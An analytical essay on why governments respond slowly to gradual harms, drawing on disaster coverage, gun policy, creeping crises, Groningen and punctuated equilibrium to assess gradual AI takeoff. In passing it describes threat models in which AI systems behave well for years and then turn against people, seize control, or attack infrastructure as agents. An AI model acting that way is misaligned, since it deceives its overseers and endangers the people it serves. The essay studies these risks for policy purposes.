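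## Do sudden harms get more attention than slow ones?

A fair test of whether sudden harms get more attention than slow ones has to compare harms of similar size. Droughts get less attention than earthquakes, for example, but that could be because the earthquakes killed more people, not because they were sudden. Few studies make this kind of comparison, and none of those described here is about AI. They do help distinguish three possible reasons for a gap: sudden harms make better news, voters don't reward prevention, and people get used to gradual change.

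### How many deaths does it take to make the news?

Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, checked whether the evening news on the big US television networks covered each of about 5,000 natural disasters that occurred outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. They counted stories from two days before a disaster's recorded date to 40 days after. They then estimated how much the type of disaster changed its chance of being covered, controlling for the numbers killed and affected, the country, the year and the month.

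The third column of the table below gives the number of deaths needed for the same estimated chance of coverage as one death in a volcanic eruption. The last column gives the share of disasters that received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, not adjusted for severity.

| Type of disaster | Share on the news | Deaths needed to match one volcano death | Share given US relief |
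|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Fire | 14% | 12 | 13% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 | 6% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 | 1% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The figure for food shortages is so large because extra deaths add little to the chance of coverage. In the model, ten times as many deaths raise it by only about 14 percentage points. Food shortages start about 64 points behind volcanoes, so they need roughly four and a half tenfold increases to catch up, which is nearly 40,000 times as many deaths. (The paper's introduction attaches the figure of 40,000 to droughts. This looks like a slip, since the paper's own table gives 2,395.)

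The same arithmetic makes the figure uncertain, because a small error in the 64 points becomes an enormous error in deaths. The data included only 38 food shortages, and 3% of 38 is a single event. Eisensee and Strömberg's standard errors imply that a food shortage might need anywhere from about 700 to more than 400,000 times as many deaths as an earthquake. Even 700 is a large gap, though their method probably exaggerates the difference. A famine can develop over many months and has no obvious starting date, so a story in its third month would not have counted.

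Suddenness doesn't fully explain the gap, though. Landslides are as sudden as earthquakes, but they need hundreds of times as many deaths to get on the news, and in the table they are closer to droughts than to earthquakes. The networks seem to have wanted spectacle, which sudden disasters often provide and slow ones seldom do. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles from 123 countries, published since 2016. The press in other countries gave much more attention to earthquakes, accidents and wildfires than to droughts, extreme temperatures and floods, even though floods can also be sudden.

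Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) argues that slow disasters leave more time for prevention but, because they are slow, don't get the attention that might lead to it. The political objection to gradual takeoff is similar, but concerns laws rather than news coverage.

Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympic Games to test whether news coverage changes what governments do, because the Games take up airtime but don't affect how badly a foreign country needs help. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to be on the news and about 6 points less likely to receive US relief. It needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 points for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening, though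 the margin of error was wide. The average effect over all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because coverage would not have changed whether most of them received relief.

So coverage can affect policy, but the last column of the table suggests that officials don't respond only to what is on television. Droughts received relief more often than earthquakes did, although the news covered them about an eighth as often. This doesn't show that officials treated the two equally, since the average drought killed about twelve times as many people. But the relief office existed to respond to disasters, and it responded to many that most Americans never heard about. An agency with a standing duty to monitor AI might likewise respond to problems that get little coverage.

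Eisensee and Strömberg suspected that the media have less influence over domestic policy, because people have more direct information about it. Hundreds of millions of people use AI and can judge for themselves whether it is helpful, but they learn very little from using it about how a new model behaves in a safety test or what a company's internal systems are doing. The public depends on the news to learn about such dangers about as much as it does to learn about a storm in India.

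### Mass shootings and ordinary gun homicides

Gun deaths allow a comparison of sudden and gradual harms that are otherwise nearly the same. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 169 mass shootings in the United States, defined as incidents in which at least four people died, excluding gang and drug killings and most family murders. These shootings accounted for only about 0.13% of US gun deaths between 1989 and 2014. The paper uses all 20,409 gun bills introduced in state legislatures from 1990 to 2014. It compares the number of bills in a state in the year after a mass shooting with the number in that state's other years, and checks the difference against the trend in other states.

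A mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The researchers estimated that it would take about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to have the same effect as one death in a mass shooting. This estimate is much less reliable than the 15% figure, because they could not distinguish the effect of ordinary homicides from zero. Based on their standard errors, the ratio could be as low as about 14 or have no upper limit. An earlier version of the paper gave a ratio of 66, according to Quartz's *Harvard researchers uncover what happens with US gun laws after mass shootings*. The victims of mass shootings and ordinary homicides also differ in ways besides how many die at once, and those differences might matter to legislators.

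This compares deaths that occur together with deaths scattered across a state over a year. It isn't strictly a test of sudden harms against slow ones, because every shooting is sudden. But much of the harm in a gradual takeoff could be scattered in the same way, across individual frauds and hospital errors, with no single day on which the total becomes obvious.

The effect mostly disappears when we count laws passed instead of bills introduced. Luca and his colleagues found no significant increase in laws that tightened gun control. In states with Republican legislatures, laws that loosened it rose by 115%, although the average state had passed only about one such law every four years. After a shooting at a high school in Parkland, for example, Florida passed a law that let teachers carry guns. The extra attention seems to have helped the side that was already in power and knew what it wanted.

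The study could have missed a real effect on stricter laws. The pairs of people hired to classify each law as tightening or loosening gun control disagreed so often that only 37% of the laws were usable in this part of the study. The method also can't detect the effect of a shooting that influences every state at once, because it looks for differences between states. In one possible exception to the result, legislatures of both parties passed more laws tightening gun control after shootings that killed ten or more people. This finding comes from only 11 cases, but it is a reason not to assume that a very large AI disaster would have the same effect as a moderate one.

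Guns, like AI and unlike earthquakes, are a product that many people own, like and want to keep. Legislators who sympathise with them can respond to a disaster by calling for more of the product in better hands. A government could respond the same way to a cyberattack by AI agents, deciding that defenders need more powerful AI and fewer rules. The parallel is limited, because American parties have argued about guns for decades and have had much less time to take fixed positions on AI. Positions can also change. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of stricter gun laws had since become better organised. He expected them to have specific policies ready whenever the issue was in the news, which is what they should do according to Kingdon's theory.

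### Voters and prevention

A gradual takeoff gives governments more time mainly for prevention, so it matters whether politicians gain from preventing harm. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in the 3,141 US counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, but on average did not respond to spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training. Yet the paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than seven dollars of damage within one election cycle, and about fifteen dollars in all.

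The study compares acting before a disaster with acting after one, and the disasters themselves may be equally sudden. It is therefore evidence about electoral reward, not about attention to slow harms. Healy and Malhotra offer several explanations for the voters' behavior, without trying to settle which is right. Relief mostly goes to individuals, whereas everyone shares the benefit of a flood barrier. The barrier may not prevent any damage until after the president who paid for it has left office. And voters can't see the damage it prevents.

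Prevented harm is probably harder to see with AI than with floods. After a flood, people can compare a protected town with an unprotected one, but if a law prevented an AI catastrophe, there would be no world without the law to compare with ours. AI rules might also lose politicians votes in a way that flood barriers don't. Most voters don't notice the taxes that pay for a barrier, but they would notice if a new law delayed or weakened a tool they used every day. The effect depends on the rule. A ban on training larger models could hold back products that people are looking forward to, whereas a duty to report serious accidents would make no visible difference to users.

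There is some evidence that voters are less short-sighted than this. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who concluded that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness and fail to make use of it. This need not contradict Healy and Malhotra, because people may value prevention but not vote on it, especially if no candidate campaigns on it. If so, politicians' beliefs about voters are part of the obstacle, and a politician who won an election on AI safety could do a lot to change those beliefs.

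### Getting used to change

A harm can grow so slowly that it stops seeming unusual. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used social media posts about the weather to study what people regard as normal. They found that people compare the weather with recent years rather than longer historical periods, and soon stop remarking on unusual temperatures that keep coming back.

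The mood of people's posts, however, remained as negative as before. Moore said in Kerlin's *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather* that extreme temperatures "still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it". When Moore and colleagues applied this shifting baseline to climate projections, they found that temperatures would hardly stand out from it at any point this century, despite large increases in absolute terms.

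As a simplified example, suppose that an AI capability score rises by 10 points a year and that people compare it with its average over the previous five years. The score will always be 30 points above that average, whether it stands at 100 or 1,000, so it will look no more remarkable this year than it did last year. If the yearly gains get larger, the gap widens, and people who judge by differences have more to notice. But people who judge by proportions might see nothing new even in a score that doubled every year, because it would always be about five times its average over the previous five years.

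AI differs from the weather in that its progress brings new kinds of ability as well as higher scores, so it can still surprise people who have got used to earlier systems. Somebody used to a chatbot that writes emails has no baseline for one that breaks into a computer network. A second difference may make it harder to campaign about AI. Unusual heat remains unpleasant after people stop mentioning it, and a campaigner could draw on that discontent. People who have got used to a more capable AI system are often happy with it, and may have no complaint until something goes wrong.

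It is also unclear how much habituation affects politics. Moore and her colleagues suggested that it could leave governments with fewer policy windows on climate. But as Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out, they did not measure whether people who stopped remarking on the heat changed their minds about climate change. Beliefs about climate change depend on political loyalties and many other things besides the weather.

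If smooth change is easy to overlook, it may help to present it in steps. In 2025, Liu, Snell, Griffiths and Dubey tested this in experiments on climate change. They showed people the same warming either as a smooth temperature curve or as yes/no data, such as whether a lake froze each winter. People thought the change was more serious when they saw the yes/no data.

AI progress could be presented the same way, by replacing a rising capability score with a list of dangerous tasks and the date an AI system first managed each one. The choice of tasks would matter, because most users would see an AI's new ability to do their tax return as good news. The experiments measured what people thought when they looked at the data, not what they would demand of a government. Officials might also get used to seeing a new "yes" every month. Even so, the experiments are a reason to be careful with premise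 2, the claim that smooth growth produces few shocks, because how smooth AI progress looks depends partly on which indicators people publish.

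## Why do slow-onset threats escape crisis response?

People may overlook a gradual change because they have got used to it, but governments also neglect slow threats that experts have described to them for decades. Some political scientists call such threats creeping crises. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, proposed a definition of the term, and the following year they tried it out on a range of cases in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021), a volume they edited. Their definition has five elements:

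1. The crisis threatens widely shared values or systems that people depend on to live, such as health care.
2. It develops over time and space, often unevenly. A drought in Syria, for example, might contribute to a migration crisis in Europe.
3. Precursor events, which are smaller events that foreshadow a larger harm of the same kind, occur along the way.
4. It gets varying amounts of attention. Experts may be alarmed while ministers are not, and public interest comes and goes.
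5. Authorities deal with it only partly or not well enough. (The published definition has "impartially", evidently a slip for "partially".)

A sudden crisis has a clear beginning and end, and nearly everyone agrees at the time that it is urgent. In a creeping crisis, the damage can build for years before most people think of it as a crisis. AIDS had been killing Americans for several years before the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis, and it did so only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

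An older classification, by Paul 't Hart and Arjen Boin, sorts crises by how fast they start and end, and calls those that do both slowly "slow-burning". The 2020 article uses "slow-burning" and "creeping" for the same thing, but the 2021 volume says the two don't match perfectly. The difference seems to be that "slow-burning" describes only timing. A slow threat that a government recognised early and handled well could be slow-burning, but it would not be a creeping crisis because it would lack the fifth element.

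### Why nobody takes charge

Governments tend to divide responsibility for dangers between regulators and risk managers, who monitor known hazards and try to prevent them, and crisis units, which take over when prevention fails. Boin and colleagues argue that a creeping crisis fits neither group's remit, because officials have not agreed that it is a risk and nothing has yet happened that they would call a crisis. A crisis unit usually needs someone to declare a crisis, and when a threat develops slowly there is no obvious day to do so.

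Responsibility may also be split between bodies that each cover part of the problem. Elin Jakobsson's chapter in the 2021 volume describes such a split in the response to people displaced by climate change. The UN's climate negotiators were fairly sympathetic to them, but the negotiations weren't equipped to deal with refugee rights. The UN refugee agency was, but its member states thought it was already overloaded.

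Experts may agree that a danger is growing but be unable to say when it will become critical, and scientific norms oblige them to admit this. Boin and colleagues think this caution makes it harder for experts to rally politicians. It also leaves officials without an agreed threshold at which they must act.

A politician who declares a crisis anyway invites the question of why nobody dealt with it sooner, and whoever takes charge can expect blame if the response fails. Boin and colleagues sum this up as "if you own it, you broke it". A leader may prefer to wait, hoping the crisis will come when somebody else is in office. Waiting can also be reasonable, because some threats go away by themselves, and a government that imposes harsh measures against one of those will lose public trust for nothing.

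Precursor events give officials something definite to respond to, but they are often small enough to manage, and managing them can make the underlying problem seem solved. Boin and colleagues compare them to a near miss at a busy airport. Investigators find that a controller was inattentive, the airport deals with the controller, and nobody asks whether too many planes are using the runways.

### The Groningen earthquakes

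Organisations with an interest in the status quo sometimes also play down the warning signs. Alexander Verdoes and Arjen Boin describe this in the 2021 volume's chapter on Groningen, a northern Dutch province with no natural earthquakes. The Netherlands discovered one of the world's largest gas fields there in 1959 and began extraction in 1963. In the 1980s gas provided up to about 18% of state revenue. The field's operator, NAM, was a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, and the state was a partner in extracting and selling the gas.

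Residents felt the first tremors in 1976. Ministers blamed vibrations in the air, probably from fighter jets breaking the sound barrier. After a stronger earthquake near a smaller gas field in 1986, Mr Van der Sluis, a geographer in a neighbouring province's assembly, argued that gas extraction was the cause. NAM suggested he was an ignorant geography teacher, and the national meteorological institute said his theory could not be true. Geologists in the United States and France had already shown that gas extraction could cause earthquakes, but both organisations replied that Dutch geology was different and saw no need for further study.

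A government-commissioned investigation accepted the link in 1993. The dispute was then about how strong the earthquakes could get. Experts had put the maximum magnitude at 3.0 in 1990, and the 1993 investigation put it at 3.3. After an earthquake of 3.4 in 1997, experts raised their estimate to 3.8, then to 3.9 in the early 2000s. Each revision presented the danger as known and limited, and in 2007 the minister approved a plan to move the end of extraction from 2040 to 2068. In 2013 the mining regulator concluded that nobody could estimate a maximum.

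Verdoes and Boin call this organised suppression. NAM's treatment of Van der Sluis supports that, but some of the reassurance may have been honest error. The province commissioned the two 1990 studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Delft University, and it had less reason than NAM to want a comforting answer.

The issue reached the national agenda in August 2012, when a magnitude 3.6 earthquake struck the village of Huizinge and led to about 2,500 damage claims. The regulator advised the minister to reduce extraction as soon as possible. He commissioned fourteen studies instead, and in the meantime the company extracted a record amount of gas. He argued that a 20% cut would lower the chance of a magnitude 3.9 earthquake over the next fourteen years only from 7% to 5.6%, and that households in four countries depended on the gas.

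The government finally decided to close the field in 2018, after an earthquake of magnitude 3.4 at Zeerijp. This was weaker than the one at Huizinge and no stronger than the one in 1997, so the size of the shock can't explain the decision. Much else had changed since 2012:

- Residents had built up an advocacy group and won the attention of the national media.
- In 2015 the Dutch Safety Board reported that the authorities had ignored the risks before 2012, and the country's highest administrative court ordered a cut in production.
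- A 2016 law required NAM to prove that its activities had *not* caused the damage people reported.
- Gas had stopped being a bargain. NAM owed over €2 billion for damage and lost property value, and strengthening about 22,000 buildings would cost around €10 billion more.

The Zeerijp earthquake probably affected when the government acted more than whether it did. Campaigners, courts and costs had already made closing the field, once unthinkable, a fairly attractive choice. That shift took 32 years from the 1986 earthquake. The harm in those years was mostly cracked houses, anxiety and lost trust, which a society could withstand while it learned. If AI has a point of no return, a response that took 32 years could easily come after it.

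### Big data

The volume's chapter on big data, by Swapnil Vashishtha and Mark Rhinard, is closer to AI in subject but less convincing as a case. The threat is the build-up of personal data held by companies and governments, which others can steal or use to manipulate people. It grew out of cheap microprocessors and personal computers, then smartphones, social media and online shopping, each of which gave people something they wanted, and no single decision created it.

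The chapter follows eight precursor events between 2013 and 2018, including Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The events tended to follow the same course. Somebody had warned the organisation, but it did little. When the breach became public, there was outrage, followed by hearings and task forces, and then people lost interest. Courts and regulators often ended the matter with a fine years later. The retailer Target, for example, agreed in 2017 to pay $18.5 million for a 2013 breach.

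Vashishtha and Rhinard attribute the weak response to dependence on the technology, the influence of the companies that profit from it, and disagreement about whether the problem is a matter of economics, national security, morality or personal choice. All three explanations apply to AI at least as well.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, is the main exception to the pattern. The EU adopted it in April 2016, nearly two years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal made headlines, although the law took effect only in May 2018. The chapter links the law to the scandal, but the EU did not need that shock to adopt the most important measure in the case.

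The "big one" that the chapter warns of has also not clearly happened. The breaches might be precursors of a society-wide disaster, or they might themselves be the harm, which would make big data a damaging but familiar kind of problem.

### Can a long crisis be a focusing event?

COVID-19 is a useful test because it developed over weeks and lasted for years, yet dominated politics. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) compares it with Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden in the way an earthquake is or confined to one place. Officials also knew about it before the public did. US health officials were preparing tests in early January 2020, while widespread news coverage began in February and March.

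The COVID-19 pandemic still captured attention. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of several new diseases in the *New York Times* and in the record of speeches in Congress from 1995 to August 2020. Mentions in both rose steeply with the number of COVID-19 cases. This is strong evidence that the pandemic got attention, but because only about nine months of that period had any cases, it is weak evidence about how long attention to a slow crisis lasts.

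Congress also passed eleven laws on the pandemic between March and mid-August 2020, the first less than seven weeks after the first reported US case. One authorised about $2 trillion in spending. Almost all paid for relief, testing or treatment, or loosened the rules of existing programmes. None reformed institutions to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues recognise that it was early to expect such reforms, but the pattern matters for AI because a long crisis can lead legislators to quickly pass laws that deal with the harm already happening and do little about the larger harm to come.

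DeLeo and colleagues later classified crises by how long they last and how fast their indicators rise. *Practicing policy learning during creeping crises* (2023) summarises their classification, in which COVID-19 was a long crisis with a rapid rise and avian flu a long crisis with a gradual one. On this view, a long crisis can work much like a focusing event if its indicators rise fast enough. But mentions of disease in Congress also increased with avian flu cases, even though there were never more than about 120 cases a year. *New York Times* coverage showed no clear increase, so officials can evidently take an interest in a slow threat without much press coverage.

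A gradual takeoff takes years, but the harm it does could accumulate quickly or slowly. If AI-enabled fraud went from rare to routine within one winter, governments might respond as they did to COVID-19. They would have less reason to respond that way if the same increase took ten years.

### How well does AI fit?

Whether AI is a creeping crisis depends on the type of danger. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and unmistakable, as when a superintelligent system seizes control. An accumulative catastrophe develops as smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer networks and economic disruption, reinforce one another and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

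This distinction is about how the harm arrives, while takeoff speed is about how quickly capabilities grow. A gradual takeoff might still end in a decisive catastrophe if AI systems behaved well for years and then suddenly acted against people once they were strong enough.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe how people could permanently lose their influence through a series of decisions that each looked sensible at the time, without any AI system trying to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to rely on it, and they will have less reason to care what people want. These changes reinforce one another,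 since those who gain economic power can use it to shape laws and culture.

The first two elements of the definition fit this scenario well. Human influence over society is a widely shared value, and the threat to it would develop over years and across many countries.

The third element, precursor events, fits gradual disempowerment badly. A company that replaces its accountants with AI has not had an accident, and its customers may be pleased with the result, so there might be nothing to investigate or commemorate. Precursor events are much easier to find for other AI dangers. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, they foreshadowed a more serious loss of control. Such incidents may therefore lead governments to focus on the risk of losing control of AI systems and pay less attention to gradual disempowerment.

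Attention to AI does vary, as the fourth element requires, but Boin and colleagues also call the absence of attention a key characteristic of creeping crises. AI in general has been prominent in politics throughout 2026, so it no longer fits that description. Accumulative risks may still fit it, because people can worry about rogue AI agents without worrying about who will pay taxes in 2040.

The fifth element, an insufficient response, is a policy judgement, and people who disagree about the size of the risk will judge it differently. The obstacles to a stronger response are easier to check. Responsibility for AI is divided among ministries of trade, defence, justice and labour. Experts disagree about which capabilities should trigger restrictions. Governments want the growth they expect from AI, much as the Dutch treasury wanted gas revenue. AI developers usually know more about their systems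 than regulators do, as NAM did about its gas field.

Suppression is a weaker parallel, because NAM denied the danger for years, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement in 2023 that AI could pose a risk of human extinction. A company that issues a general warning can still hide a particular failure, but nobody had to overcome a united denial by the industry to make the subject public.

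Groningen's residents won because they could sue, vote, get on television and make the gas unprofitable. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, gradual disempowerment would weaken those means of correction, so a society that waited as long as the Netherlands did might no longer be able to use them.

### Does the label fit any unsolved problem?

Critics could object that "creeping crisis" is just a name for a problem that somebody thinks the government should have solved. Almost any disaster has earlier events that look like precursors in hindsight, and people forget the similar events that led to nothing.

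Boin and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing creeping crises from chronic problems such as poverty, inequality and congested roads. They argue that a creeping crisis is new, uncertain and able to mobilise a whole society if it erupts. They don't apply this distinction consistently, because the opening of the 2021 volume lists growing inequality among the threats that governments should be treating as large-scale crises. *Practicing policy learning during creeping crises* concedes that there are no clear thresholds between types of crisis, and that creeping crises share features with other hard policy problems to varying degrees.

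The hindsight objection is weaker for AI, because researchers described accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment before either had happened. Those researchers could still be wrong. Boin and colleagues expect only a few creeping crises to do real damage, and they have no reliable way to tell in advance which ones.

A more serious difficulty is that the definition of a creeping crisis includes an insufficient response. A collection of these crises can therefore show *how* governments neglect slow threats, but not how often. To measure how often, researchers would have to choose cases without regard to the response, as with Birkland's *potential* focusing events. For example, they could list the slow threats that experts had identified by 1980 and count how many of them governments dealt with in time. The list might well include antibiotic resistance and climate change, along with any threats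 that governments handled so early that hardly anyone remembers them.

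## Does a growing problem eventually force a large policy change?

Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts that governments will not neglect slow problems indefinitely, though the history of creeping crises can give the impression that they do. In this theory, policy barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly, and a problem that grows smoothly can cause the abrupt change without any disaster. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out the theory in a 1993 book. They took the name from evolutionary biology, where it describes evolution by dramatic shifts instead of steady development.

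### Policy monopolies

*Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011), a textbook chapter on the theory, explains that governments can't pay attention to everything at once, so senior politicians deal with a few issues at a time and leave the rest to officials and specialist groups. In a given field, a small number of agencies, legislators and interest groups may come to control policy, which Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. A monopoly needs institutions that limit who can take part in decisions, and a policy image, an accepted way of understanding the issue. For example, governments restrict tobacco when they see smoking as a health problem, but support the industry when they see it as a source of jobs and revenue. The members of a monopoly can keep outsiders away by presenting their field as dull, technical or already taken care of.

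Groups that lose inside a monopoly can take the issue to a different venue, another institution with the authority to decide, such as a court or a legislature. In the 1960s, US environmental groups were losing regulatory decisions made by one branch of the federal government, so they appealed to members of Congress who had not been involved before. Congress passed an environmental law in 1969 that gave the groups more access to the courts and prepared the way for the Environmental Protection Agency. Each new venue brings in people with a different image of the problem, and their arguments attract still more people, so policy can change quickly once a monopoly starts to break up.

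Nuclear power in the United States went through the whole sequence, and its policy monopoly was failing years before the accident at Three Mile Island. After the Second World War, the government supported the industry in the hope of cheap electricity and independence from imported oil, and left the details to the Atomic Energy Commission, private companies and a few congressional committees. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised safety concerns at licensing hearings. In the 1970s, negative press articles began to outnumber positive ones, and more congressional committees took up the issue.

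Before ChatGPT, US AI policy had a dominant image of this kind, since innovation was the leading theme in most of the federal documents that Schiff studied. But a policy monopoly depends on outsiders not paying attention, and AI has been too prominent in 2026 for the concept to fit AI policy as a whole. It may still fit narrower subjects that few outsiders follow, such as technical standards for testing models.

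### Why a smooth problem gets an abrupt response

*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) bases the theory on how officials handle information. Officials usually have plenty of information but too little attention to give it. Ideally they would combine many indicators, weight each by its reliability and relevance, and adjust policy in proportion to the result. In practice they tend to fix on one or two indicators and ignore the others until they no longer can. For instance, US policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated the matter as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse came out. While officials ignore an indicator, the gap grows between their current policy and the one they would choose if they took all the information into account.

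Institutions add a second obstacle, which political scientists call friction. A law needs the agreement of committees, parties and often two chambers, and opponents can block it at any of these points. A small problem may not be worth the effort of overcoming that resistance. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compare the result to an earthquake. Friction holds two tectonic plates in place while pressure builds, and when they finally slip, they move violently because of the accumulated pressure, not because the push suddenly increased. In politics, officials may not respond to a worsening indicator in its early years. Once it passes some threshold, they rush to make up for lost time and may create an agency to deal with the problem.

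If this is right, the event just before a reform may explain when the reform happened better than why, as with the earthquake that preceded the decision to close the Groningen gas field.

Jones and Baumgartner tested the effect of friction in a computer simulation. In each period, a simulated government received a random signal about the state of the world. If the signal plus whatever had accumulated from earlier periods passed a threshold, the government responded fully. Otherwise it responded only partly or not at all, and the unanswered part carried over to the next period. Over a million periods, the signals followed a bell curve, but the responses included more tiny and more huge ones than a bell curve would. Pressure could also "blow over" when a signal in the opposite direction cancelled it.

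### The evidence from budgets

Researchers have tested the theory mostly on government budgets, which put many different policies on one scale. They calculate the percentage change in each spending category from one year to the next and plot all the changes together. If governments adjusted their spending in proportion to many independent influences, the changes should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences tends to be normally distributed even if the separate influences are not.

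The actual plots have a sharp peak and fat tails. Baumgartner (2012) describes a plot of changes in about sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008. The great majority of changes were between −5% and +15%, but many were very large. Some increases were so large that he had to group the most extreme ones together at +150% to make the graph readable.

Kurtosis is a number that measures this shape. To calculate it, take each change's distance from the average change, raise it to the fourth power, average the results, and divide by the square of the variance:

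K = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ (variance)²

Kurtosis gives extreme values a lot of weight because it uses the fourth power of each deviation from the mean. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose 98 of 100 programmes keep the same budget, one gains 50% and one loses 50%. The kurtosis of these changes is 50. If half of the programmes instead gained about 7% and half lost about 7%, the variance would be the same but the kurtosis would be 1.

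A single extreme value can greatly inflate ordinary kurtosis, so researchers often prefer L-kurtosis. In random samples of four changes, L-kurtosis is high if the distance between the smallest and largest tends to be big compared with the gap between the middle two. It can't exceed 1, and it is about 0.12 for a normal distribution. Workman and Thomas (2024) note that it works well with small samples, but that scholars disagree about whether it captures what the theory means by a punctuation.

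Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues calculated L-kurtosis for 32 kinds of political activity in the United States, Denmark and Belgium, and none was normally distributed. For everything except elections and budget totals, they generally measured how the shares of different topics changed from year to year. These are some of their figures:

| L-kurtosis (normal = 0.12) | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
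|---|---|---|---|
| National elections | 0.22–0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Bills | 0.21–0.23 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Laws | 0.25 | not reported | 0.29 |
| Budgets | 0.48–0.54 | 0.43–0.49 | 0.64 |

(The Danish figure for bills includes government reports.)

They concluded that policy becomes more punctuated at each stage, from public demands through legislative work to budgets, because each stage has more friction than the one before. The budget figures strongly support this. The figures for laws are less convincing, at least in the United States, where laws were no more punctuated than presidential elections. The seven US series on legislative and executive activity have an average L-kurtosis of about 0.26, the same as the four series on elections and news coverage. Ordinary kurtosis does rise between the two groups, but it is the less reliable measure. The weaker evidence on laws matters for AI because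 safety policy depends more on laws than on spending. The law series also count how many laws deal with each topic, so a weak law counts as much as a strong one.

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found the same budget pattern in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary, though local governments were less punctuated. In most of these systems, increases were more punctuated than cuts. A study of French spending since 1820, which Baumgartner and colleagues cite, found the pattern nearly as strong when it left out periods of war and foreign occupation. Large changes in spending evidently don't require large shocks, although the French study did not exclude smaller ones.

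However, fat tails don't prove that governments ignore problems and then overreact. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* points out that the inference works only if changes in the problems governments face are normally distributed, which requires the problems to be equally variable at all times. If these changes had a standard deviation of 1 in nine years out of ten and 5 in a turbulent tenth year, a government that responded in perfect proportion would produce policy changes with a kurtosis of about 16. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that all the institutions in a country face the same problems, so turbulent years can't explain why budgets are more punctuated than laws. But some of that difference could come from how researchers measure budgets and laws.

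Governments could also change policy suddenly for reasons other than friction. Politicians copy one another, much as investors do in a bubble. News coverage also shifts in bursts, even though editors can change the subject without needing approval. In Jones and Baumgartner's simulation, friction alone produced a distribution of budget changes with a lower peak and thinner tails than the real US distribution, which they attribute to the lack of such cascades in the model. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warned that the graphs researchers had used to fit budget changes to a simple mathematical law can mislead; two of the three had worked on the 2009 paper that announced the law.

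I would add two more basic limits to this evidence, which apply to AI and any other slow problem. A plot that pools all the changes discards their order, so it can't show whether the largest increases came after long neglect of a growing problem. It also leaves out problems that never received a budget, so permanent neglect wouldn't appear in these data.

### A toy model of a law chasing a growing danger

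The following simple model is only an illustration of what the theory implies when a danger grows smoothly. Suppose the severity of an AI danger starts at 1, the most that existing policy can handle. The government starts work on a new law only when severity reaches four times what its current policy can handle. The law takes 12 months to pass, and its drafters design it for the severity they see when they begin. No accident or other shock occurs.

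| | Severity doubles every 4 months | Severity doubles every 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the law begins | Month 8 | Month 96 |
| Severity at that time | 4 | 4 |
| Law takes effect | Month 20 | Month 108 |
| Severity at that time | 32 | About 4.8 |
| Severity compared with what the law can handle | 8 times | About 1.2 times |

In both cases the government ignores the danger for a while and then makes a large change. With slow growth, it does nothing for eight years, but the law is nearly adequate when it takes effect. With fast growth, it starts work on a law within a year, but the law is eight times too weak when it takes effect. If the government immediately begins a second law, designed for a severity of 32, that law takes effect in month 32, when severity is 256, so it is also eight times too weak.

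The shortfall on arrival is 2^(L/D), where L is the time it takes to pass a law and D is the doubling time. The threshold for acting doesn't affect it. If the government acted when severity had doubled instead of quadrupled, the first law would come four months earlier in the fast case but would still be eight times too weak. Passing the law in six months would reduce the shortfall to about 2.8 times. Drafters could also design the law for the severity they expect when it takes effect, or make its requirements tighten automatically as severity rises.

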